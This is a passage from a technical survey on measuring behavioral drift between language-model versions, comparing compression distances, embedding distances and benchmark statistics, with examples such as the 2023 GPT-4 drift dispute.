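
### Why malware is also the best case

Despite these problems, malware is now the field in which compression does best against ordinary methods. *Detecting Malware with Information Complexity*, by Alshahwan, Barr and colleagues (2015), describes a detector that measures a suspect program's NCD to a set of known malicious and harmless programs. A trained classifier uses these distances and how well the program compresses by itself. The detector was 97.1% accurate, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. On malware collected over two years instead of a few days, accuracy was 95.2% and the false-alarm rate was 5%. Alshahwan and colleagues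 chose 7-zip, whose window can be as large as 4 gigabytes, after finding that gzip, winzip and bzip2 gave larger distances between a file and itself.

Hurwitz and colleagues compared compression with three standard classifiers on Android malware and on AG News, a collection of news items that belong to one of four topics. The standard classifiers used counts of short byte sequences for malware and of words and word pairs for news. The table gives the accuracy of the best configuration on each side:

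| Training data | Malware, compression | Malware, standard | News, compression | News, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 example per class | 0.396 | 0.181 | 0.344 | 0.314 |
| 10 examples per class | 0.766 | 0.540 | 0.513 | 0.509 |
| 1,000 examples in total | 0.807 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| All examples | 0.936 | 0.852 | 0.906 | 0.927 |

Compression clearly outperforms the standard classifiers on malware at every size, but on news it performs about as well as they do, and slightly worse when there is plenty of data. The figures for all examples come from conditional code length because computing the NCD for every pair would have taken too long.

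Hurwitz and colleagues attribute the lead of compression distances on malware to a lack of good features for executable files. A compressor finds repeated byte strings of any length without anyone having to specify them. In ordinary prose, words are already good features and are easy to count.

Drift resembles the malware problem when an update introduces a new stock refusal or list template, because the same strings will recur across many responses. Changes in what a model recommends are more like differences in news topics, and could be harder to detect, because the old and new responses may discuss the same topic in almost the same words.

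### Images joined end to end

Hurwitz and colleagues also tested MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, joining the bytes of two images end to end before compressing them gave an accuracy of 0.27, not far above the 0.10 expected from guessing. Adding the two images pixel by pixel instead, with no other change, raised the accuracy to 0.85.

A file stores an image row by row, so two similar digits share few exact byte strings if one is a pixel further to the left or slightly darker. Adding the images pixel by pixel works better because it puts one digit on top of the other. If the digits have the same shape, their strokes mostly overlap, and the combined image is not much more complicated than either digit alone. If the shapes differ, the combined image has more detail and takes up more space.

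The repair worked only for small groups of images. With 1,000 training images, the best compression method reached 0.886, close to the standard classifiers' 0.891. With the full training set, compression reached 0.385 and the standard classifiers reached 0.969. Computing all the NCDs now took too much computation, and a compression model built from thousands of digits represented its class no better than a single digit did.

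Compression distances can fail on medical images because of both the images' size and how they are represented. In a preprint of the malware paper, Borbely mentions a small test on 66 mammograms, in which rearranging the files raised bzip2's accuracy at identifying cancerous images from 26.6% to 62.5%.

Text is better suited to joining end to end, because a phrase has the same bytes wherever it occurs. But the logs of models that use tools may store each response with timestamps, random identifiers and fields whose order varies, which add bytes unrelated to behavior. An evaluator should remove or standardize these in the same way for both versions before compressing the logs.

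### One text in two alphabets

Serbian can be written in the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, and Cebrián Ramos compared Serbian versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in both. A compressor can match almost nothing between the two versions except formatting such as spaces and numbering, even though they have the same words in the same order.

Cebrián Ramos therefore developed a method meant to recognize translations without a dictionary. It ignores the characters and uses only where strings repeat within a text and how long the repeats are. If a phrase appears in the first and fifth paragraphs of a document, its translation is likely to appear in about the same places in the translated document.

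For model responses, the obvious risk is a change of language. If an update makes a model answer some Spanish prompts in English, the distances will rise even if the advice is the same. This is real drift, but it would hide any change in content. Typography can have a similar but smaller effect. A curly apostrophe takes three bytes in UTF-8 and a straight one takes one, so switching between them interrupts every matching string that contains "can't" or "don't". Converting both versions' punctuation to the same form removes this difference.

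### The dispute over zipping in 2002

"Language Trees and Zipping" (Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto, *Physical Review Letters*, January 2002) used gzip to recognize languages, identify authors and draw a family tree of languages. Goodman (2002) objected in "Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping" that the method was neither new nor good.

Goodman tested zipping on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, where the task was to tell which of the 20 groups a post came from. Goodman compared it with Naive Bayes, a simple program that picks a group based on how common the post's words are in each one. On 192 test posts, zipping made 91 errors and took 85 minutes, while Naive Bayes made 26 errors and took 5 minutes.

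In *On J. Goodman's comment to Language Trees and Zipping*, Benedetto, Caglioti and Loreto (2002) replied that their own test on the same collection gave very different results. They appended each of 200 random posts to every reference text in turn, measured how many bytes the post added to the compressed file, and assigned the post to the group of the reference text where it added the fewest. With gzip, this method chose the right group 86.5% of the time, about as often as Goodman's Naive Bayes. They agreed that compression was slower.

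Benedetto and colleagues did not know exactly how Goodman had applied their method, and a difference in procedure may explain the disagreement. If Goodman joined all the posts from each group into one file, gzip's window would have covered only the last few posts. Benedetto and colleagues' success may also not have depended on recognizing topics. Posts in discussion groups often quote the post they answer, so a compressor can find the right group by matching the quoted text.

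The same could happen with model responses. Some models repeat the user's question before answering it, and an update that stops this habit would raise the distances between versions. Repeating the test after removing text copied from the prompt would show how much of the measured drift came from the copying.

### The gzip classifier of 2023

A similar dispute followed in 2023 over *"Low-Resource" Text Classification*. Jiang, Yang and colleagues combined gzip with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new text the label of the most similar labeled texts. They reported that this simple program outperformed BERT, a widely used neural language model, on all five datasets that differed from BERT's training data. Four of the five were in languages with few digital resources.

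The scoring favored gzip. The program looked at the two nearest texts and, if their labels differed, counted the answer as right when either label was correct. The blog post *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023) summarizes Ken Schutte's objection that using two neighbors makes little sense. If their labels agree, the second neighbor adds nothing, and if they disagree, the usual solution is to choose the closer one. Another analysis, *gzip knn* (2023), notes that the original paper did not score the competing methods as generously.

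In the earlier dispute, gzip's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.5% when Benedetto and colleagues counted a post as correct if either of the top two reference texts came from the right group.

*Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) compared gzip with classifiers that use only the words in a text, not their order. Even when ties counted in its favor, gzip averaged 0.820 accuracy over seven datasets, compared with 0.878 for a trained word-based classifier and 0.881 for BERT. The gap was wider on 20 Newsgroups, where gzip scored 0.685 and the trained word-based classifier scored 0.853. A nearest-neighbor program that measured word overlap, and needed no more training than gzip, scored 0.704.

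The averages leave out an eighth dataset, in Filipino, because its training and test data overlapped. On that dataset, gzip's accuracy was 0.998. Overlap helps any classifier, but it is ideal for a compression-based one, which only has to match the test text to an exact copy among the labeled texts.

The 2026 figures for AG News are a fairer comparison of compression with word counts. Compression's accuracy of 0.906 is respectable, but word counts reached 0.927, so compression made about 29% more errors. News topics are also an easy kind of meaning for a compressor to detect, because sports and business articles use different names and phrases.

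This history suggests some precautions for drift tests. An evaluator who compares the NCD with another detector should run both on the same responses at the same false-alarm rate. A distance based on shared words is a useful control because it takes little compute and works with the same permutation test. If it detects the drift just as well, the compressor probably adds little. The evaluator should also check for exact duplicates. If a provider sometimes returns a stored response instead of generating a new one, the within-version baseline will be too low, and the permutation test may raise a false alarm because it treats the copies as independent samples.

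Granados Fontecha found that removing the most frequent words of the language, while preserving the structure of the text around them, can help a compressor group documents correctly. Words such as "the" and "of" occur in documents on every topic, so removing them gives more informative words greater weight. The same method could hide drift in values, because "not" is also a very frequent word, and without it, advice to sign a contract looks the same as advice not to sign it.

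### Language models as compressors

*Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) tested whether a stronger compressor would improve on ordinary ones, which may not capture meaning well. The paper used a small language model, RWKV, to compute the NCD. A language model can serve as a compressor because its next-token probabilities can be turned into a short code. The paper compared RWKV with gzip, zstandard and LZMA on three text collections, with 5 to 100 labeled examples per class.

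RWKV compressed far better than any of the others. It reduced AG News texts to 24.8% of their original size, compared with 78.5% for gzip. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, the figures were 24.8% and 82.4%. But classification using RWKV's distances was more accurate than classification using gzip's only on AG News. It was about as accurate on 20 Newsgroups and less accurate on DBpedia. Two other small models, GPT-2 and OPT, were also more accurate than gzip on AG News and less accurate on DBpedia. The tests used only 100 texts per trial because running a language model on every pair takes a lot of computation.

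A 2025 paper by the same researchers is subtitled "Better compression yet worse accuracy". Hurwitz and colleagues suggest a reason in their 2026 introduction to the field. The NCD requires compressing two texts joined together, but a language model's training data rarely contains two unrelated news items or encyclopedia entries run together. The first text may therefore do little to improve the model's predictions of the second.

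Better compression sometimes helps. Raising zstandard's compression level from 3 to 15 improved accuracy in 82 of 110 configurations, although the average gain was only 0.016. In an earlier experiment with images, neural compressors also did better than traditional ones.

Using a language model to compute the distances also creates a problem, because the distances depend on the model's weights and a hosted model could change between measurements. An evaluator can avoid this by running a fixed copy locally and keeping it for as long as the old measurements matter.

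### Responses of a few words

Very short texts also cause trouble because they contain little repetition and the fixed parts of the compressed file take up much of the space. In Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff's experiments, LZMA made short texts 7% larger on AG News and 11.5% larger on DBpedia.

LZMA still classified these texts about as accurately as gzip and zstandard. The fixed overhead occurs once in C(xy) and once in the size subtracted from it, so it cancels in the numerator of the NCD. It remains in the denominator, where it makes all distances smaller. If all texts are about equally long, the order of the distances stays roughly the same.

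The overhead becomes misleading when lengths differ. In the earlier example, gzip's 18 extra bytes lowered the distance between two unrelated responses of 400 compressed bytes from 1 to 0.96. For two unrelated responses of 30 compressed bytes, the distance is 30/48, or 0.63. Suppose an update replaces long responses with short ones, and no two responses have anything in common. The distance between an old and a new response is then 0.96, and E is 2 × 0.96 − 0.96 − 0.63 = 0.33. Without the overhead, all three averages would be 1 and E would be 0, so although the model has changed, this large value comes entirely from gzip's file format.

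Borbely states that a normal compressor should compress an empty text to nothing. gzip turns an empty text into 20 bytes, so an evaluator can correct for this overhead by subtracting 20 bytes from every compressed size.

Subtracting 20 bytes from each compressed size does not help when gzip misses a repeat. gzip compresses "Yes" to 23 bytes, "No" to 22, "YesNo" to 25 and "YesYes" to 26. The distance between "Yes" and "No" is (25 − 22)/23, or 0.13. The distance between "Yes" and another "Yes" is (26 − 23)/23, which is also 0.13, because gzip does not use a match that starts at the first byte of its input. The subtraction changes both distances to 1. These distances would not change if a model switched from "Yes" to "No" on every question.

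## How does it compare with distances between embeddings?

Like the NCD, a distance between embeddings needs only a model's responses and works with the same permutation test. Under the NCD, texts are similar if they share strings, while embeddings come from a neural network that has learned from examples which texts belong together.

### From responses to points

The network, called an encoder, converts a response into a list of numbers, the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, for example, produces 4,096 numbers for each token, and averaging them over the tokens gives one point for the response. The distance between two responses is the straight-line distance between their points. Many studies use cosine similarity instead, which is 1 if two points lie in the same direction from the origin and 0 if their directions are at right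 angles.

The simplest drift metric compares two versions prompt by prompt. If P(i) and Q(i) are the points for the old and new responses to prompt i, and there are N prompts, the mean per-prompt distance is

D(P,Q) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖P(i) − Q(i)‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for straight-line length. Like the NCD, this metric needs a within-version baseline to account for sampling noise.

An evaluator with several responses per prompt can average each version's embeddings and measure the distance between the two averages. This removes much of the noise, but it also hides any change that leaves the average the same. Suppose advice to rent lies at 0 on a line and advice to buy at 1. If the old version recommended each half the time, and the new one always gives advice exactly halfway between, both averages are 0.5 and the distance is 0. Averaging over all prompts together hides even more changes, because a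 shift toward renting on one prompt can cancel a shift toward buying on another.

Comparing whole clouds of points avoids this. The statistic E does so if straight-line distances replace the NCDs. In the last example, an old and a new response are 0.5 apart, two old ones are 0.5 apart on average, and two new ones are 0 apart, so E is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same structure but uses similarities:

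MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

The similarity k between two points is 1 when they are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance d between them grows. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly k falls.

Straight-line distances between embeddings have strong negative type, so in theory E can detect any difference between the two versions' embedding distributions, given enough responses. The NCD lacks this property, so it offers no such guarantee. However, E computed from embeddings cannot detect differences between texts that the encoder places at the same point.

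### A map of 32 models

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, applied such distances to 32 models from six families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral. Each model gave one response to each of 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks. Qiao and colleagues embedded the responses with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and compared the models in three ways:

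- The mean per-prompt distance, as defined above.
- A compressed score. Every pair of models has 10,000 distances, one per prompt. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of prompts that varies most from pair to pair, and the score ignores all other disagreement.
- The Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy, which compares the pattern of distances among one model's own responses with the pattern among another's. It ignores which response belongs to which prompt, so a model that gave all the right answers to the wrong questions could be at distance 0 from one that answered correctly.

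Of the 32 models, 21 had their nearest neighbor in their own family under the mean per-prompt distance, 17 under the compressed score, and 14 under the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy. The rank correlation with the mean distance was 0.92 for the compressed score and 0.77 for the Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy.

Qiao and colleagues also measured drift as the distance between consecutive releases in a family. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was far larger than any later one. Steps between releases from 2024 to 2026 were smaller and roughly similar across families. Later models also tended to be closer to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and average distance to other families. The closest pair of all was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini, which were released more than two years apart, with GPT-4o mini in between.

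These steps are a rough measure of drift between versions, partly because some connect models of different sizes. The Claude sequence, for example, goes from Sonnet 4.5 to Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.5. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the distances also include sampling noise. The amount of noise is unknown because there is only one response per prompt.

The ranking of distances hardly depended on the encoder. Three other encoders, one of them 73 times smaller, gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original distances. Qiao and colleagues also ran a token-level check, which uses MMD to compare the responses' sets of token embeddings instead of averaging each set first. The resulting distances had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the distances between averaged embeddings. Because the check used the same encoder, it shows that averaging the tokens loses little, but not that the encoder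 captures the right differences. Encoders that agree on which of 32 models are far apart may still disagree on whether a small update changed anything.

The distances do not identify the cause of a change, and Qiao and colleagues state that they cannot tell whether new data, different training or different decoding settings produced the drift. Qwen2.5-72B was an outlier with all four encoders, second only to GPT-2, and the reason could lie in the model, its settings or the service that delivered its responses. Qiao and colleagues prove that two models must behave similarly if they have learned similar target behavior with little error, but they could not measure either quantity, so the theorem does not explain the convergence they found. Two models can also be close because they make the same mistakes, so similar behavior is not necessarily correct.

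*LLM DNA* measures the distance between a model before and after fine-tuning, which compression research has not yet done. It joins the embeddings of a model's responses to 600 prompts into one long list, then shortens the list with a random projection. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, fine-tuned on sets of 10 to 10,000 math examples, the distance from the original model was already 0.69 after 10 examples and rose only to 0.80 after 10,000.

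That steep start is hard to interpret because ten examples probably taught the model little math, but even a slight change in the weights can alter the wording of many responses. Every reported distance is between the original model and a fine-tuned copy, with no repeat run of the original for comparison. The result shows that fine-tuning affects the distance, but not that a larger distance means the model learned more.

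### How much of a model's signature is wording?

An embedding distance is useful mainly if it captures something beyond the choice of words, which a compressor already registers. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested what makes models recognizable. They collected about 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier to name the source of a response. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered set:

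| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting marks only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is almost enough to identify a model. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy. This is encouraging for compression-based distances, because a compressor can pick up favorite words and phrases. Text with its letters in random order, which resembles the byte-shuffling control, contains much less information about which model wrote it.

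But the signature also survives paraphrase and translation, which replace most of the original words. Sun and colleagues conclude that models differ in meaning too. The signature may survive partly because a paraphrase usually keeps the length of a response and the order of its points. A one-paragraph summary also removes most of that structure, so the 58.1% for summaries is stronger evidence of a difference in content.

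The signature is weaker between related models. A classifier told four sizes of Qwen2.5 apart with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Responses from one model with different sampling settings were barely distinguishable. Fine-tuning can make copies of the same model easy to tell apart. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on responses by Llama and another on responses by Gemma, and a classifier distinguished the two with 98.9% accuracy. Fine-tuning different models on a common source makes them harder to tell apart. After two different base models had trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

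These results do not carry over directly to embedding distances. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on 10,000 labeled responses per model, so it could learn which features separate the models. An ordinary embedding distance is not trained this way and weights every direction in the space equally, including directions unrelated to the update.

### Opposite advice, similar embeddings

Encoders often represent negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared sentences with their negations and with other sentences that people had rated for similarity. Eight widely used general-purpose encoders placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a close paraphrase in about 23% of cases. When the alternative was only a roughly similar sentence, the negation was closer about half the time. On a harder test, where guessing would give 33% correct,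 three larger encoders built on language models scored between 55% and 82%.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which embeddings place a sentence closer to its contradiction than to a sentence that agrees with it. With the popular encoder MPNet, "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real."

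Value shifts are often changes of stance, and Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested these directly. They took 875 opinions that people had written about issues such as abortion and the minimum wage. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion twice, once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words and once with the same stance in different words. An encoder succeeded if it placed the version with the same stance closer to the original:

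| Encoder | Correct |
|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% |
| BGE-large | 6.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the shared words strongly misled three of the four encoders. On natural data, where people who agree often use similar words, the same encoders were right 58% to 65% of the time when predicting which of two statements a person would prefer. Much of that accuracy evidently came from the overlap in wording.

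Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the encoder used to make the map of 32 models, has the same weakness. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed it to find arguments for or against a claim. In one test, 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on the right topic but on the wrong side.

Fine-tuning reduced that error to 2%, but on another dataset the share of retrieved arguments with the right stance on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Blair and colleagues also trained sentence-T5-XL on 750 artificial examples, which raised its accuracy on the reworded opinions from 48.3% to 80.0%. They got a similar result without changing the encoder by using people's votes on a topic to learn which combinations of the embedding's numbers reflect stance, so the information was already in the embedding but the standard distance gave it too little weight.

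### Long responses

An encoder has a maximum input length, and text beyond it has no effect on the embedding. Qiao and colleagues' main encoder processed at most 1,024 tokens of each response, and two of their alternatives processed at most 512. This made little difference in their study, because the median response had about 80 tokens and fewer than 5% had more than 512. The limit would matter much more for long texts such as reports or coding sessions. Newer encoders accept longer texts. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2*, for example, accepts up to 8,192 tokens.

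Even when a text fits within the limit, its beginning tends to affect the embedding more than its end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared embeddings of whole passages with embeddings of their parts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the similarity to the whole was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found a bias toward the beginning in all eight encoders it examined, and suggests that the cause is developers cutting off long texts during training.

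Embeddings' bias toward the beginning of a response is a problem for drift tests if a language model discusses the options first and gives its recommendation last. Splitting each response into sections and embedding them separately reduces the bias, but the evaluator then has to decide which sections to compare. PPMd processes the whole response without this bias, as does gzip if the response fits within its window.

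### When the encoder itself changes

A monitoring program that runs for years may outlast its encoder. Embeddings from different encoders are not comparable, even if the encoders are successive versions of the same model. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) tested this with versions 1 and 1.5 of the encoders BGE and GTE. It used each version to search a collection embedded with version 1.5, compared the top ten results, and concluded that the versions are incompatible in practice.

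Engineers have found partial fixes for search engines that switch to a new encoder. *Cost Scales with Change, Not Corpus Size* (2026) embeds a small set of texts with both the old and new encoders and computes the rotation that best aligns the two sets of points. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trains a small converter from the new embedding space to the old one, which preserves 95% to 99% of the search quality that re-embedding every text would give.

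Converting points from one encoder to match another's is good enough for many searches but risky for a drift test. If the old responses are embedded with the old encoder, and the new responses are embedded with the new one and then converted, any conversion error affects only the new responses. The permutation test would correctly find a difference between the two sets of points, but the change of encoder would have caused it.

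The safe solution is to save the responses, not just their embeddings, and embed the responses from both versions again with the same encoder. Keeping a fixed local copy of the encoder also works, as it does for a language model used as a compressor. Ordinary compressors have a milder version of this problem, since a new release may produce slightly different file sizes, but an old copy of gzip is small and easy to keep running.

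### Which changes would each distance detect?

The earlier comparison on 38 models did not vary the type of change, so the table below gives expectations, not measurements. It assumes that the change affects many responses and that everything else stays the same.

| Change | Expected effect on the NCD | Expected effect on the embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice, now in tables or lists | Large | Small to moderate |
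| Same advice in new phrasing | Large | Small to moderate |
| New wording for refusals | Large | Small but consistent |
| Opposite advice in the same words | Very small | Usually small |

Reformatting adds strings that recur throughout the new responses and breaks up phrases that used to match, so the NCD should rise. The distance between embeddings should change less if the encoder was trained to place texts on the same topic close together. Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence that formatting is only part of what distinguishes models. When they instructed four smaller models to write in plain text, the accuracy of identifying them fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

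Rephrasing affects E only if it is systematic. A model that words its advice differently every time already has a high within-version baseline, so more of the same variation adds nothing to E. If an update makes the model use certain new phrases often, the NCD should detect the change more readily than an embedding would. But wording affects embeddings too. In one of Blair and colleagues' examples, an opinion was less similar to a reworded version of itself (0.82) than to a version with the opposite stance (0.87). An embedding test could therefore also flag a change in phrasing alone.

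A small distance between versions can still be statistically significant. Suppose the old version always refuses with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and the new one with "I'm not able to assist with this request." The sentences share few strings but have almost the same meaning, so the NCD between them should be large and the embedding distance small. But each version always repeats itself exactly, so both embedding baselines are 0 and even a small distance between the versions is distinguishable from them. With enough responses, both tests should detect the change. Both distances should be large if the new version refuses requests that the old one answered, because a refusal differs from an answer in both wording and content.

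Reversed advice in the same words is the hardest change for both methods to detect. As shown earlier, adding "not" to a response barely changes the NCD. Studies have measured embeddings' failures with negation and stance, but mostly on texts much shorter than a typical response. In a response of several hundred words, one reversed sentence would probably change the average of all the token embeddings even less.

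Labeled examples can help an embedding. With only about 50 labeled comparisons on a topic, Blair and colleagues' learned weighting outperformed the encoder they had fine-tuned for opinions in general. A compressor has no internal features to reweight. The nearest equivalent is to use labels to choose the reference texts, as Sarasa Durán and colleagues do. Either approach requires the evaluator to know in advance which topic might shift.

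A researcher could test the table without any fine-tuning. They could take stored responses from one version, make each of the four changes to a known share of them, and use both tests to compare the result with unaltered responses from the same version. The table could then give the smallest share that each test detects instead of the words "large" and "small".

Until someone does this, an evaluator can run both tests on the same responses, each at the 2.5% level to keep the combined false-alarm rate at or below 5%. If only the NCD test is significant, the most likely explanation is a change in wording or format, and reading a few pairs of responses should show whether this is right. If neither test is significant, the new version may still be giving the opposite advice in similar wording.

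## How does it compare with benchmark scores?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. To check for drift, an evaluator runs the same benchmark on the old and new versions and compares the scores. The result is easier to interpret than a distance between texts. An NCD of 0.65 means little by itself, but a fall from 80% to 75% on medical questions means the new version makes more medical mistakes, unless the difference is noise.

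### How small a change can 500 questions detect?

A benchmark score is an estimate, because the benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have included. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 questions and a score of 80%, that is 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it has to reach about 5 points to be significant at the 5% level. Because noise can also hide a real change, the true change has to be about 7 points for an 80% chance of detecting it.

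An evaluator can do much better by comparing the versions question by question, because both tend to get the same easy questions right and the same hard ones wrong. Suppose the old version gets 400 of the 500 questions right and the new one gets 385, a drop of 3 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the p-value is 0.25. But suppose the versions differ on only 25 questions, of which 20 went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the update had not affected skill, each of these questions would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time.

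This method is McNemar's test. It ignores the 475 questions on which the versions agree. The same drop is weaker evidence if more questions changed. With 55 losses and 40 gains, the score still falls by 3 points, but the p-value is about 0.15. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) gives a formula for planning such a comparison. If the two versions differ in correctness on a share r of n questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 · √(r/n). For 500 questions, that is 4.0 points if r is 10% and 2.8 points if r is 5%.

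With enough questions, the test can detect very small changes. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 questions to compare a large Llama model with a copy that stored some intermediate results at lower precision, and found a statistically significant drop of 0.3 points. They also repeated runs of a smaller Llama model with changes that should make no difference, such as different hardware, and between 1.3% and 2.8% of its scores flipped. At that rate, an unchanged model would show about 7 to 14 flips on 500 questions.

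Averaging over repeated responses reduces the noise further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to variation in a model's answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if an evaluator compares single runs without pairing the questions. Either pairing the questions or averaging over many responses to each one lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions and averaging removes the noise from varying answers, so each helps more when combined with the other.

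These calculations assume that the questions are independent and that only the version has changed. Accounting for questions that share a reading passage tripled the standard error on one benchmark that Miller examined. When Zhuang and colleagues tried three prompt templates on small samples of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their four models' scores varied by 2 to 10 points. This is another reason to send both versions identical prompts.

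### When the score barely moves

A benchmark score can stay stable because gains and losses cancel, as in the earlier examples of quantized models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that quantization and similar methods usually changed a model's accuracy by 2% or less, while often changing 5% or more of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Measuring the share of answers that change in this way can therefore reveal drift that the score doesn't show.

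However, the share of flipped scores doesn't show whether a model got better or worse. Kübler and colleagues tested two lower-precision variants of the same Llama model, in which 8.7% and 9.0% of the scores flipped. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a highly significant drop. A compression distance has the same weakness, because it measures only how much has changed.

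Benchmarks can also become too easy. This is called saturation, which here means scores near 100%, not distances near 1. If the old version answers 495 of 500 questions correctly, even a perfect score for the new version fixes only five answers. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 0.06, so no improvement on this benchmark can be significant at the 0.05 level. The benchmark can still reveal a loss of skill, but only one severe enough to cause mistakes on easy questions.

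Questions that are far too hard are equally uninformative. When Kübler and colleagues gave the smaller Llama model the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro ten times each, with some randomness in the sampling, it got 5,604 either always right or always wrong. Leaving these out nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the questions that flipped in two lower-precision variants. A compression distance does not need questions of the right difficulty, because two correct responses can still differ in their explanations, though most of that difference could be wording.

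### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made drift between versions a widely discussed subject. They gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same prompts on eight tasks, at a temperature of 0.1. These are GPT-4's results on seven of them:

| Task | Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
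| Counting numbers with a certain arithmetic property | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that require combining several facts | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Programming problems | Code runs as delivered and passes the tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion survey | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

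GPT-3.5 sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Its accuracy on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often the two versions gave different answers. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, about three times the drop in accuracy. On the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. When they ran the survey twice on the same version, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Kaplan calls these two figures the closest published counterpart of a null test. Both are well below 27%, so sampling noise explains only a small part of that change. The 12.2% on the medical exam is harder to interpret because it has no such baseline.

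Critics soon argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study did not show a loss of ability. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its expensive initial training, from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change at any time. In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have had a perfect score. The critics added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. On the larger set, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The default guess had changed, but neither version seemed to be testing the numbers properly.

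The figures in the table come from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version classified 98.7% of these numbers as composite, so it was right about half the time. But the March version reached 84%, far above the 50% a fixed guess would get, probably because the two sets of composites differed in difficulty. The critics had chosen products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. The March version recognized numbers divisible by 2 or 5, so it could do well on the random set while still guessing on the critics' set.

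A change in response style accounts for much of the remaining drop. The prompt asked the model to think step by step. The March version did so in 638 characters on average, while the June version just answered yes or no. When Chen and colleagues removed the request for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to 9.

The programming result depended even more on format. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the whole response invalid as a program. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%. This turned a 42-point drop into an 18-point gain, although with only 50 problems the gain falls just short of significance in an unpaired test. Format also explains part of the apparent improvement on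 questions that combine several facts, because the March version sometimes found the right answer but did not give it in the format that the surrounding software required.

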